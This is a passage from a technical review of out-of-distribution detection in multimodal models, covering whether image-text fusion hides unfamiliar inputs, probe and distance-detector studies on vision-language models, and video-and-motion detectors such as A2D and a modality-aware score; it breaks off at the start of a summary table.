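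For the image embedding, the researchers hid the question from the model and averaged the last-layer vectors at the image positions. For the question embedding, they hid the image and averaged the vectors at the question positions. For the joint embedding, they gave the model both inputs, averaged each group of positions separately, and took the mean of the two averages. All three embeddings come from the same layer, so depth is constant. A dataset's shift is the average Mahalanobis distance of its samples from the VQA v2 training data.

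After ordinary fine-tuning, image shifts were minimal everywhere except on VizWiz, and question shifts were larger for the far datasets. The joint shift was larger than either single shift on every test set. This is evidence against the general claim that fusion hides out-of-distribution inputs. If fusion regularly cancelled or shrank differences, at least some datasets should have moved closer to the reference data once the image and question were combined.

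#### Larger distances and better separation

A larger distance does not by itself mean that a detector separates familiar from foreign inputs better, because that also depends on how much the distances vary. In this invented example, the distances are normally distributed:

| Embedding | ID distance (mean ± SD) | OOD distance (mean ± SD) | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 45 ± 2 | 51 ± 2 | 98% | 9% |
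| Joint | 45 ± 10 | 55 ± 10 | 76% | 74% |

The joint embedding puts the OOD data further away, but it is by far the worse detector. Huang and colleagues publish histograms of the distances, which show spread, but no AUROC. They also use different cutoffs for calling a sample OOD: 45 for the image distance, 50 for the question distance and 60 for the joint distance. A distance of 55 therefore counts as OOD for the image embedding but as normal for the joint embedding.

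As a check, the researchers repeated the comparison on some of the datasets using maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar inputs are within each dataset and across the two. By this measure, the joint shift was the largest on only one of five OOD datasets after fine-tuning, and on none before it. This is weak evidence against the main result, because most of the values lie just above 20, which is probably a floor. The usual estimate also compares each input with itself, and with 1,000 samples per dataset, this alone contributes 2/1,000, or 20 after the researchers' scaling by 10,000. Only TextVQA and VizWiz are clearly higher, at about 22 to 24.

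#### What drives the joint distance

The average joint shift could be large even if unusual images barely affected it. For each dataset, Huang and colleagues computed how strongly a sample's joint distance correlates with its image distance and with its question distance. The correlations averaged 0.32 for images and 0.34 for questions before fine-tuning, and 0.29 and 0.48 after ordinary fine-tuning. A correlation of 0.29 means that image distance accounts for only about 8% of the variation in joint distance, so a sample with an unusual image could easily have a typical joint distance. However, most of these datasets contain few unusual images, which lowers the correlation whether or not fusion hides them.

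Of the samples with a joint distance above 60, 45.8% had an unusual question with a normal image, 9.7% had an unusual image with a normal question, and 14.8% had an unusual image and an unusual question. In the remaining 30% or so, presumably neither part exceeded its own cutoff. These samples might be odd combinations of ordinary parts, which only a joint embedding can detect, or they might result from the choice of cutoffs.

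To measure how often fusion hides an unusual image, one would need the percentage of samples with unusual images whose joint distance is normal. The same data would provide this percentage, but the paper reports only the make-up of the samples that the joint distance flags.

PaliGemma's attention weights show no sign that the model neglects unfamiliar images. In familiar samples, question tokens gave 1.90 times as much total attention to other question tokens as to image tokens. In samples with a joint distance above 60, the ratio fell to 1.42, so the image received a larger share. Attention is weak evidence of influence, but if the image had even less influence in unfamiliar samples, the ratio would probably rise.

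### Joint and separate states in two recent models

Zhang and colleagues come closest to the proposed test, although they trained their probes to recognise unsafe requests and did not study OOD detection. A probe is a linear classifier fitted to a model's internal vectors while the model stays unchanged.

The main experiment uses groups of four image-text pairs. Each group combines two scenes, such as fresh and spoiled food, with two requests, such as how to serve the dish and what the picture shows. Only the pair that combines the spoiled food with the serving request is unsafe. The probe succeeds if it gives that pair the highest score of the four. A probe that uses only the image cannot distinguish the two requests about the spoiled food, and a probe that uses only the text cannot distinguish the two dishes, so neither can exceed a 50% success rate.

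The researchers compared two kinds of input to the probe. The joint state is the vector at the last prompt position after the model has processed image and text together. The separate states come from processing the image without the request and the request without the image, and then concatenating the results. The table gives the success rate in per cent:

| Model | Layer | Joint state | Separate states, concatenated |
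|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35 (last tested) | 83.1 | 85.9 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 7 | 93.0 | 85.9 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 23 (last tested) | 55.6 | 80.3 |

At the intermediate layers, fusion had evidently not removed the information the probe needed. At the last layer of SmolVLM2, a probe on the joint state did little better than one on a single modality, while a probe on the separate states still reached 80.3%. This would be expected if the final fused vector had lost part of the information the model received.

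The differences for Qwen3-VL-8B are probably too small to interpret. All the success rates in the table are consistent with a test set of 71 groups, with ties counted as fractions. If the test set is that size, 2.8 percentage points correspond to two groups. The gap at the last layer of SmolVLM2 would be about 17 groups, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

A probe can succeed on this task even if the model has not combined image and text in any interesting way. If it gives one point for spoiled food and one for a request to serve it, only the unsafe pair gets two points. So Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their probes reveal a fusion mechanism. The probe's simplicity is still useful for testing whether fusion hides an input, because the probe succeeds whenever both pieces of information are still present in a readable form.

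#### Adding an uninformative input

Other experiments in the paper resemble the dilution example, in which normal text features made a strange image harder to detect. In one, Zhang and colleagues paired each of 198 photographs with a harmless and a harmful request. Both requests come with the same photograph, so it cannot help to tell them apart. With a plain grey image in place of the photograph, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B reached an AUROC of 96.5%. With the real photograph, a separate probe trained for that case reached 93.9%. For SmolVLM2, the figures were 93.6% and 90.7%.

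The reverse happened on MSSBench, a safety benchmark in which each image always has the same label, so the request adds no information about the label beyond what is in the image. On unseen images, including the request lowered the AUROC for SmolVLM2 by 9.0 to 9.5 percentage points, depending on the layer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.7.

An uninformative modality can therefore make the informative one harder to read from a fused vector, even for a classifier trained on the right labels. The effect might well be larger for a distance detector, which has no labels for identifying the relevant features. However, the effect varied a lot between the two models. The labels also describe the content of the request and the scene, which matters more to the answer than traces of a scanner or a hospital's writing habits, so these experiments may underestimate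 how much of those traces fusion removes.

The researchers built these controls because existing benchmarks were too easy to solve from one modality. On the public benchmark MMSafeAware, simple colour statistics separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 100%. A before-and-after test on OOD pairs could have the same flaw. For example, if all foreign images were slightly darker, a high AUROC on the fused vector would show only that information about brightness had survived fusion.

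### Distance detectors inside LLaVA

A distance detector fitted only to familiar pairs can work very well on fused vectors, at least when the foreign inputs are very different. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested this on jailbreaks, inputs designed to get past a model's safety training. The researchers took features from layer 16 of LLaVA, about halfway through its language model, and fitted two detectors to 414 harmless image-question pairs from the MM-Vet benchmark. One detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, and the other uses the distance to the three nearest familiar inputs. They tested both on the remaining MM-Vet pairs and on jailbreaks from three other collections.

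The Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 99.4% and the nearest-neighbour detector 96.4%. With features from FLAVA, which also combines image and text, they reached 97.7% and 88.7%. FLAVA is a separate model, so this comparison does not measure what LLaVA's own features contained before fusion.

The detectors may have recognised where an input came from rather than whether it was harmful, because all the harmless inputs came from one benchmark and all the jailbreaks from others. A two-dimensional plot in the paper shows clean separation in this setting but considerable overlap once the researchers include more datasets. This weakens the evaluation of jailbreak detection, but it is encouraging for OOD detection because it suggests that a difference in source was still easy to detect after image and text had passed through half of the language model. However, jailbreaks often look unlike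 ordinary questions, and a matching image-text pair from another hospital would be harder to detect.

The detector also estimated its covariance matrix from only 414 samples. LLaVA's vectors have 4,096 entries, but 414 samples can vary in at most 413 directions. In the other 3,683, the distance depends on the variance that regularization assigns, so the 99.4% may depend on how the regularization was chosen.

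#### Flagging harmless but unfamiliar inputs

A detector that responds to unfamiliar sources should also flag harmless inputs from a new source. The researchers showed this for JailDAM, an existing detector, but not for the distance detectors on LLaVA. JailDAM trains a network to reconstruct the CLIP features of harmless inputs, then flags inputs whose features the network reconstructs badly. When the test set included harmless medical images with questions and some harmless text-only instructions, the AUROC fell from 91.3% to 70.6%, and the share of flagged inputs that were harmful fell from 94.9% to 56.9%. The average reconstruction error was 0.099 for familiar harmless pairs, 0.158 for harmful ones and 0.166 for the medical pairs.

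An OOD detector would be correct to flag the medical pairs. Flagging them is an error only if the goal is to find harmful inputs. These results also come from CLIP features, so they provide no evidence about LLaVA's fused vectors.

To reduce such false alarms, the researchers trained new detectors on both harmless and harmful examples. These detectors score an input by whether it lies closer to the harmful examples or the harmless ones. On LLaVA, they still flagged between 10.1% and 20.3% of harmless test inputs on average, depending on the method and the layer. (This share is the paper's "false positive rate", which is not the same as FPR95.) The harmless test inputs came from datasets outside the training data, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the error, but the researchers did not test the same detectors on harmless inputs from familiar datasets.

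### Detection from the last layer

In *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026), Yeon, Ha and colleagues compare a model's prediction from image and text together with its predictions from each alone. Their detector, FlowGuard, uses only the probabilities for the first token of the answer. It reduces these to four numbers that measure how far the joint prediction departs from each separate one, how well the separate ones agree, and whether combining the inputs makes the model more certain. An isolation forest, which detects anomalies by how quickly random splits of the data isolate them, learns the normal range of these numbers from 10,000 VQA v2 pairs. FlowGuard separated harmful from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 94.2%.

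A baseline applied the same kind of anomaly detector directly to the model's last-layer vectors. With it, harmful inputs still led to a harmful response in 24% to 54% of cases, compared with 3% to 14% with FlowGuard. FlowGuard's better result doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because it runs the model two more times with one input missing.

The baseline's accuracy losses also give a rough estimate of how visible a new domain is at the last layer. Flagged inputs receive no answer, so flagging lowers accuracy. The baseline reduced accuracy on VQA v2 from 79.4% to 68.4% and on VizWiz from 56.2% to 41.5%. If it flagged questions regardless of whether the model would have answered them correctly, it flagged about 14% of the familiar VQA v2 pairs and only 26% of the foreign VizWiz pairs. The same calculation for FlowGuard gives flag rates of about 3% on VQA v2 and 4% on VizWiz.

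So the last-layer vectors seem to have contained some information about the source, but the isolation forest used it poorly. An isolation forest splits one feature at a time and can easily miss a difference spread over thousands of features. Yeon and colleagues did not apply it to image or text features from before fusion, or train a classifier on the last-layer vectors, so their results cannot show how much of this information fusion had removed.

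### Choosing a layer

The results from LLaVA and SmolVLM2 suggest taking fused vectors from a middle layer. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* chose layers by how clearly they separated harmless from harmful prompts with nearly the same wording. The best were layers 14 to 16 in LLaVA and 20 to 22 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Layers chosen this way may not be good for detecting inputs from a new hospital.

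Most research on which layer to use for OOD detection has studied image encoders, before any fusion takes place. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) computed an MCM score from each layer of CLIP's image encoder by passing the layer's output through the projection that CLIP normally applies only at the end. In most of the models they tested, the last layer was the best single layer, but averaging the scores of several layers often worked better. They call this averaging "fusion", although it does not combine an image with a text.

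To choose the layers without any OOD data, they compute the averaged scores of familiar images for each candidate combination, sort the scores into a histogram, and pick the combination with the lowest entropy

H = −Σ_b p_b log p_b,

where p_b is the share of scores in bin b. Low entropy means that familiar images have similar scores. It does not guarantee that foreign images have different ones, since a score that was the same for every image would have an entropy of 0 and detect nothing. With ImageNet-1k as the familiar data, the method lowered the average FPR95 of one CLIP model by more than 11 points, but it made one of the four cases worse:

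| Foreign images | FPR95, last layer only | FPR95, selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 30.67% | 15.98% |
| SUN (scenes) | 37.41% | 45.58% |
| Places (scenes) | 43.67% | 35.71% |
| Textures | 57.34% | 25.51% |
| Average | 42.27% | 30.70% |

The best layers also depend on the data. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) applies a similar method to UniMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, and finds that signs of OOD inputs appear at different depths for different kinds of medical image. In *CLASP* (2026), extra layers helped detect subtle shifts in MIDOG, a collection of tissue images, but fewer layers worked better for chest X-rays with unfamiliar content. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) argues that a fixed combination of layers cannot adapt to individual inputs, so it selects layers for each image.

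These studies don't measure the effect of adding text, but they do affect how to test it. If the signal in an image encoder can be stronger at one layer than at another, comparing only the encoder's last layer with the language model's last layer could make fusion look harmful or harmless just because of the choice of layers. A fair test would measure the signal at several layers in both the encoder and the language model.

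### Evidence for and against hiding

The best evidence that fusion hides information comes from the last layer of SmolVLM2, where the probe could no longer recover from the joint state what it could recover from the separate ones. The probe also did worse when an uninformative photograph or request was added, which supports the milder claim that the information survives but is harder to find. Both results concern safety labels, and both were weaker in the larger Qwen3-VL-8B.

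PaliGemma's joint distances and the near-perfect detector on LLaVA's middle layer are evidence against the claim that fusion generally hides OOD inputs. WOOD's classifier is further evidence because it recognised Indiana pairs from fused CLIP features, although that form of fusion keeps the image and text features separate.

These results are compatible because they were measured at different points in the models. The PaliGemma embedding averages over all image and question positions, and the LLaVA detector uses a middle layer. The loss in SmolVLM2 occurred in one vector at the end of the network. A foreign pair could be easy to recognise through most of a model but hard to recognise in the vector that determines the answer.

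The correlations in PaliGemma, FlowGuard's last-layer baseline and the work on image encoders cannot settle whether fusion hides out-of-distribution inputs. For the first two, the missing comparison would require no new model or data. Huang and colleagues already have image, question and joint distances for every sample, so they could calculate an AUROC for each distance and count how many unusual images the joint distance misses.

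## Detectors that compare each modality with the combined prediction

A detector can also use the relation between predictions. Suppose one classifier uses only an X-ray, another uses only the report, and a third uses both. All three learned from the same labels, so their outputs on familiar pairs should follow a consistent pattern. If the X-ray classifier predicts "collapsed lung", the report classifier predicts "pneumonia", and the combined classifier predicts one of the two with near certainty, the pair should be flagged for review.

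The separate predictions come from features that exist before fusion, so the limit on detectors that use only the fused vector h does not apply to these detectors. FlowGuard makes this kind of comparison in a generative model. Most of the research, however, uses short videos of human actions and no text. The usual modalities are the video frames and the optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames. Software computes the optical flow from the frames, so these two modalities are less independent than an X-ray and a report.

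### Disagreement between video and motion

*MultiOOD* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built from five collections of action videos, with more than 85,000 clips in total. Its near-OOD tests divide the actions in one collection into known and unknown ones. Its far-OOD tests take the unknown actions from other collections, so both the content and the source are new. These tests exclude every action that also occurs in the familiar data, such as 31 of the 101 actions in UCF101 when HMDB51 is the reference. The benchmark therefore doesn't test familiar actions filmed for another collection, which would be the video counterpart of a new-domain pair.

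The researchers trained one classifier on the video features, one on the optical flow features and one on the two concatenated. They then measured the L₁ distance between the video prediction p and the flow prediction q,

‖p − q‖₁ = Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

which is 0 for identical predictions and 2 for predictions with no overlap. On HMDB51, it averaged 0.63 for known actions and 1.42 for unknown ones. Their explanation is that the model has learned nothing about unknown actions, so each classifier guesses from its own kind of evidence.

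Agree-to-Disagree (A2D) is a training method meant to widen this gap. For a training clip with true class c, it removes entry c from both predictions and pushes the remaining entries, p̄ and q̄, apart. The loss is

L = L_cls − γ·D(p̄, q̄), with D(p̄, q̄) = √(½ Σᵢ (√p̄ᵢ − √q̄ᵢ)²).

L_cls is the average classification loss of the three classifiers, D is the Hellinger distance, and γ sets the weight of D in the loss. If the two classifiers being compared both give "run" a probability of 0.8, "walk" 0.15 and "jump" 0.05 for a clip of someone running, then D = 0. If the flow classifier instead gives "walk" 0.05 and "jump" 0.15, D rises to 0.16 and the loss falls, although both classifiers still give "run" a probability of 0.8.

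The table shows what A2D did for the energy score of the combined classifier in the near-OOD tests, in per cent:

| Collection | FPR95, standard training | FPR95, A2D | AUROC, standard training | AUROC, A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 43.36 | 39.22 | 87.46 | 88.84 |
| UCF101 | 22.52 | 9.81 | 96.06 | 98.16 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 76.68 | 66.98 | 68.29 | 72.45 |
| Kinetics-600 | 68.75 | 64.59 | 75.49 | 76.45 |

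Most of the other scores that Dong and colleagues tried also improved, and accuracy on known actions barely changed. (Their full method adds synthetic outliers.) It is less clear that the disagreement explains the improvement, because A2D uses it only during training. At test time, a standard detector scores the combined output or features without comparing the two modalities.

Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues (2026) used the disagreement itself as a score in *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition*. It was a weak detector on Kinetics-600, even in a network trained with A2D. This need not contradict the averages of 0.63 and 1.42, because those come from HMDB51 and two groups with different averages can still overlap substantially. A model that often misclassifies known actions will also have many known clips on which its video and flow predictions differ.

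Dynamic Prototype Updating (DPU), published in 2025, builds on A2D. Doorenbos and colleagues describe its contribution as dynamic weighting during training. Like A2D, it uses standard scores for detection. They retrained DPU with its official code and three random seeds. With scores based on output probabilities, the published FPR95 averages on the near-OOD tests were 41.8% for DPU and 43.0% for A2D. In the retrained versions, DPU averaged 45.0% and A2D 44.4%. One far-OOD value rose from 7.2% to 19.3%. The earlier papers reported single runs, so differences of a point or two between these methods mean little.

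### Predicting the combined output from the separate ones

Doorenbos and colleagues' detector works on an already trained network and compares the combined prediction with the one expected from the separate predictions. It has four steps.

**Fitting the relation.** For each class c, let a_c be the logit from the video classifier, b_c the logit from the flow classifier and f_c the logit from the combined classifier. Using familiar validation clips, the detector finds the weights that best predict the combined logit by least squares:

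f̂_c = w₁,c·a_c + w₂,c·b_c + w₀,c.

The fit has only three numbers to estimate per class, and using 1% of the validation clips gave nearly the same results as using all of them. On HMDB51, the correlation between f̂ and f was 0.998. This close fit is not very surprising, because the combined classifier in this network is apparently linear in the concatenated features.

**Measuring the error.** For a new clip, the detector converts both sets of logits to probabilities and takes the ordinary distance between them,

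s(x) = ‖softmax(f̂) − softmax(f)‖₂.

This differs from measuring disagreement between the modalities, as some invented clips with three possible actions show. Here, w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and w₀ = 0 for every class:

| Clip | Video logits | Flow logits | Estimate | Combined logits | L₁ disagreement | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | 0.36 | 0 |
| B | (4, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | 1.89 | 0 |
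| C | (4, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | (5, 0, 0) | 1.89 | 0.70 |
| D | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.71 |

In clip B, the modalities disagree completely, but the combined prediction falls between theirs as usual, so s is 0. In clip D, s is high because the modalities agree completely and the combined prediction still differs from theirs.

**Adding a feature distance.** The detector also concatenates the video and flow features and computes their covariance on the training data. It then computes a Mahalanobis distance r(x) using only the directions in which familiar clips vary least, which together account for less than 0.5% of the variance.

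**Normalising by the logits.** Finally, the detector rescales s and r so that, on familiar clips, each has the same mean and standard deviation as the largest combined logit. It multiplies them by 0.4 and 1.25 to get s′ and r′. The score, which is higher for less familiar clips, is

g(x) = (exp s′ + exp r′) / (Σᵢ exp fᵢ + exp s′ + exp r′).

The formula treats "unfamiliar" as one more class that competes with the known actions. A confident combined prediction lowers the score, and a large s or r raises it.

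#### Results on MultiOOD

The table compares the average FPR95, in per cent, of the modality-aware detector on DPU-trained networks with that of the best standard detector on networks trained with A2D or DPU. GEN is a score computed from the output probabilities, and ViM combines energy with a feature score.

| Test | A2D | DPU | Modality-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-OOD, Kinetics-600 as reference | 50.2 (GEN) | 45.9 (GEN) | 39.7 |
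| Far-OOD, HMDB51 as reference | 13.2 (ViM) | 11.1 (ViM) | 10.1 |
| Near-OOD, four collections | 44.4 (output probabilities) | 44.8 (ViM) | 43.1 |

All of these results are for video and optical flow. The largest drop, from 45.9% to 39.7%, comes mostly from one collection. The FPR95 fell by 15.0 points, from 52.6% to 37.6%, with UCF101 as the foreign data, and by 2.4 to 4.1 points with the other three collections.

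How much of the gain comes from comparing predictions? Doorenbos and colleagues removed the signals one at a time, with Kinetics-600 as the reference data and FPR95 in per cent:

| Signals | Near-OOD | Far-OOD (HAC) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the combined logits | 64.8 | 46.8 |
| s alone | 64.1 | 57.1 |
| r alone | 71.6 | 52.7 |
| s and logits | 64.6 | 47.5 |
| r and logits | 64.8 | 41.7 |
| All three | 64.0 | 41.6 |

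Leaving out s raised the FPR95 by 0.8 points in one test and 0.1 in the other. The researchers conclude that every component is important, but in these two tests the feature distance and the logits performed almost as well without s. The weights may be one reason s adds so little. Suppose the largest logit has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 on familiar clips. A typical clip then has s′ = 4 and r′ = 12.5, and because the formula uses exponentials, s would have to be about 7 standard deviations above its mean to contribute as much as an ordinary r. Still, s is a much better score than plain disagreement between video and flow. It lowered the FPR95 by 9.9 points in the Kinetics-600 near-OOD test and by 16.0 points with HMDB51 as the foreign data.

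#### When the modalities mix earlier

In the networks so far, video and flow features meet only in the final classifier. Vision-language models mix their modalities through many layers of attention, so Doorenbos and colleagues also replaced the combined classifier with a transformer. In their "early fusion" network, the transformer uses cross-attention from its first layer, and in the "mid-fusion" network from halfway through. Both still start from separate video and flow encoders. The table gives the accuracy on known actions and the average far-OOD FPR95 on Kinetics-600, in per cent:

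| Fusion | Accuracy | Best output score | Best feature score | Modality-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 75.2 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 39.7 |
| Mid | 74.4 | 58.0 | 51.0 | 45.2 |
| Early | 72.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 46.6 |

The modality-aware detector still performs best in all three networks. The other columns are more relevant to whether fusion hides unfamiliar inputs. With attention between the modalities, the best score based on output probabilities or logits got worse by 12 to 14 points, while the best feature score got worse by only 3 to 4. We would expect this pattern if deeper fusion hid more of an anomaly from the output than from the features. However, the networks also differ in architecture and accuracy, and Doorenbos and colleagues, who did not design the experiment to answer this question, warn that both affect detection.

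In another of their tests, with kitchen videos as the reference and Kinetics-600 as the foreign data, adding a modality did not hide anomalies. The FPR95 was 15.4% for video alone, 48.5% for sound alone, and 12.8% for video and flow together. Adding sound to video and flow lowered it to 10.8%, even though sound detected little by itself.

Adding the method to an existing model without separate classifiers could take little extra training. The researchers added such classifiers to networks trained without them, fine-tuned for one epoch, and got almost the same results (an FPR95 of 34.2% instead of 33.8% on HMDB51). A generative vision-language model has no fixed list of classes, though, so its developers would have to choose one or compare token probabilities, as FlowGuard does.

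#### No single score suits every shift

Whether the output, the features or a combination works best depends on the reference data and on how much the inputs differ from it. ViM was the best standard score for DPU networks with HMDB51 as the reference, but GEN was better with Kinetics-600. The contrast was sharpest with video, flow and sound from EPIC-Kitchens. ViM had an AUROC of 98.0% for clips from another collection but only 52.0%, close to chance, for unknown actions from the same kitchens. The best score based on output probabilities had AUROCs of 78.8% and 73.3% on the same two tests.

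The modality-aware detector scored 98.0% on the other collection, matching ViM, and 65.5% on the unknown kitchen actions, so it was the best on average but not in both tests. A good average is useful to someone who does not know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect, but a detector still needs testing on the shift that matters locally, such as data from a second hospital.

### Counterparts for image and text

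Unlike these, the detectors for images and text mostly add or multiply several scores for familiarity and fit, and they do not estimate a relation between separate and combined predictions.

#### A score for images and dialogues

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *'No' Matters*, developed a score for an image accompanied by a long dialogue about it. CLIP encodes both, and small networks trained on familiar data estimate how well the image and the dialogue each fit the known labels. If s_I is the label score of the image, s_T that of the dialogue and s the cosine between them, the combined score is

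g = s^γ · (α·s_I + (1 − α)·s_T).

A pair gets a high score if its parts fit each other and at least one of them fits a known label well. With γ = 0, the similarity has no effect.

The researchers used COCO photographs with dialogues about them, treated "animal" as the unknown label, and added 10,000 mismatched pairs. With the best-fitting label for each input, the FPR95 averaged over six ways of computing the label scores was 62.1% for the image alone, 69.8% for the dialogue alone and 58.8% for the combined score. Cosine similarity helps detect mismatched pairs, for which it was typically about 0.15, compared with 0.25 for matching pairs.

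Gao and colleagues then removed the mismatched pairs, leaving only foreign pairs in which the image and dialogue matched and had the unknown label. Including the similarity now raised the average FPR95 from 48.5% to 58.1%, which is worse than using the image alone (52.4%).

Multiplying a label score by a similarity that carries no information can make detection worse. Suppose a familiar pair has a label score of 0.9 and a foreign pair has 0.7. If their cosines happen to be 0.20 and 0.28, the products are 0.18 and 0.196, so the foreign pair looks more normal. Images and dialogues about animals match each other as well as those about any other topic, so the cosine only adds noise to a label score that worked better alone.

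This is the closest these papers come to the problem of matching but unfamiliar pairs. But the animal photographs and dialogues come from the same source as the familiar ones and differ only in subject.

#### Two branches for endoscopy images

Yue, Treanor and colleagues (2026), in *DBMF*, combine a text comparison with a measure of visual familiarity. Their system detects disease in images from inside the digestive tract, with healthy tissue as the reference data. One branch compares the image with prompts such as "a photo of normal" followed by a class name. If sⱼ is the scaled cosine with class j, this branch computes

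S_t = Σⱼ sⱼ − 2 maxⱼ sⱼ,

which is low when the image fits one class much better than the rest. The other branch computes S_v, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the image features to the nearest class mean. After putting both on a common scale, the detector adds them:

S = S_t + ω·S_v.

The table gives the FPR95 in per cent with DeiT, a vision transformer, as the image encoder:

| Collection | Text comparison | Image distance | Both |
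|---|---|---|---|
| Kvasir-v2 | 34.52 | 22.86 | 18.40 |
| GastroVision | 63.96 | 60.51 | 51.90 |

The sum also beat each branch alone when the image encoder was changed, which suggests that the branches detect partly different sets of images. Yue and colleagues used values of ω between 1 and 3 without explaining how they chose them, so the reported gain may be too high. The system's only text input is prompts with class names, not reports, and the healthy and diseased images come from the same collections.

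#### Frozen and adapted versions of CLIP

In MM-Log, the comparison is between two versions of the same model. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Similarity*, keep one copy of CLIP's image encoder frozen and adapt another to the familiar classes, using a few labelled images per class. They do the same with the text prompts. This gives a frozen and an adapted image vector, v₀ and vₐ, and a frozen and an adapted text vector for each class, t₀ and tₐ, all of length 1. The score for a class is

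S = (v₀ + vₐ)·(t₀ + tₐ) = v₀·t₀ + v₀·tₐ + vₐ·t₀ + vₐ·tₐ,

and an energy score combines the values for all classes. The adapted encoder may have learned a shortcut, such as a typical background, and so match a foreign image to a known class. The mixed terms are meant to reveal this, because the frozen vectors never learned the shortcut.

Tamang and colleagues support the idea with a bound. Let δ be the larger of two angles, the one between v₀ and vₐ and the one between t₀ and tₐ. The sum of two unit vectors at an angle α has length 2 cos(α/2), and a dot product cannot exceed the product of the lengths. Hence

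S ≤ 4 cos(δ/2).

If adaptation has turned a vector far from its original direction, the score cannot be high, even if the adapted vectors match well. If each of the four image-text angles is at most ε, then S ≥ 4 cos ε. When δ for a foreign image is more than twice the ε of the familiar images, a threshold between the two bounds separates the foreign image from the familiar ones.

With CLIP's usual cosines, this guarantee almost never applies. A familiar image whose four cosines are all 0.3 has S = 1.2, and the upper bound falls to 1.2 only when δ reaches 145°, so adaptation would have to nearly reverse a vector. Training cannot fix this by bringing the adapted vectors closer together, because ε must also cover the angle between v₀ and t₀, which is frozen. The angle between t₀ and tₐ depends only on the class, so it cannot distinguish a foreign image from a familiar one that matches the same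 class. The paper acknowledges that the bound establishes sensitivity to drift but does not show that foreign images drift more.

MM-Log's measured results are stronger than its theory. With ImageNet-1k as the familiar data, its FPR95 averaged 18.53% on four collections of clearly different photographs, lower than the best rival method's 23.40%. On three collections closer to ImageNet, it averaged 41.32%, lower than the best rival's 52.68%. MM-Log did worse on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, where its FPR95 was 10.53% and the best rival's was 1.16%.

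Removing terms from the sum shows where the gain on the four different collections comes from:

| Terms in the score | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| v₀·t₀ | 42.63% |
| vₐ·tₐ | 45.88% |
| v₀·t₀ + vₐ·tₐ | 46.61% |
| vₐ·t₀ + vₐ·tₐ | 41.77% |
| v₀·tₐ + vₐ·tₐ | 21.37% |
| All except v₀·t₀ | 19.86% |
| All four | 18.53% |

Adding the mixed term that pairs the frozen image vector with adapted prompts cut the FPR95 by more than half, while adding the one that pairs the adapted image vector with frozen prompts cut it by only 4 points. This difference counts against the idea that the benefit comes from checking adapted vectors against frozen ones in general. A simpler explanation is that the frozen image encoder preserves differences that adaptation removes. That would fit the DINOv2 experiment, where fine-tuning on one domain made images from other domains much harder to detect. Testing v₀·tₐ alone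 would help decide between these explanations, but the comparison does not include that test.

### Comparing features instead of predictions

A prediction contains much less information than the features it is computed from, so two modalities can agree on a label even when their features are inconsistent. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested both kinds of comparison in systems with three modalities. They disturbed one modality at a time with an adversarial attack, a small change chosen to cause as much error as possible.

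Their defence uses an odd-one-out network, which takes the features of all three modalities and outputs four probabilities, one for each modality being disturbed and one for none being disturbed. The system also contains four small fusion networks, one that uses all three modalities and three that each leave out a different one. The final representation is the average of their outputs, weighted by the four probabilities, so a modality that looks disturbed has little influence.

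The researchers compared a network that receives the original features ("unaligned") with one that receives differences between the modalities' separate predictions ("aligned"). The table gives the percentage of inputs for which each network gave the right answer, where guessing would give 25%:

| Task and disturbed modality | Unaligned features | Aligned predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions: none | 66.8 | 55.9 |
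| Kitchen actions: video | 73.4 | 54.7 |
| Kitchen actions: optical flow | 88.6 | 41.3 |
| Kitchen actions: sound | 84.7 | 52.8 |
| Sentiment in film reviews: none | 94.8 | 80.3 |
| Sentiment in film reviews: sound | 95.3 | 90.4 |
| Sentiment in film reviews: video | 91.2 | 87.3 |
| Sentiment in film reviews: text | 86.4 | 78.5 |

The original features were better in every row, and in all four comparisons on a third task, detecting objects on the road. Reducing each modality to a prediction evidently discards information that helps identify the disturbed modality. The advantage of the original features was larger for kitchen actions, where, according to Yang and colleagues, the modalities share less information.

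The defence also preserved some accuracy. When the attack targeted the video of kitchen actions, a system that concatenated the features classified none of the actions correctly. Adding the odd-one-out network raised accuracy to 16.8%, compared with 31.4% on clean inputs. But the network was trained on examples of such attacks, so it is unclear how well it works on inputs that are merely unfamiliar. It also flagged about a third of the clean kitchen clips as disturbed.

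A mismatch between an image and a text does not show which one is wrong. With three modalities, a detector can flag the one that is inconsistent with the other two.

### Pairs that are foreign in the same way

An X-ray from Indiana with its own report is a difficult case for all of these comparisons, because the image and the report match and neither is disturbed. Suppose the patient has pneumonia, and the image classifier, the report classifier and the combined classifier all predict it. The disagreement is close to 0, and so is s if the combined classifier follows the separate ones as usual. To detect the pair, a system needs a separate measure of how familiar the pair's features are.

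| Method | What it compares | Other signals at test time | Foreign inputs in the tests |
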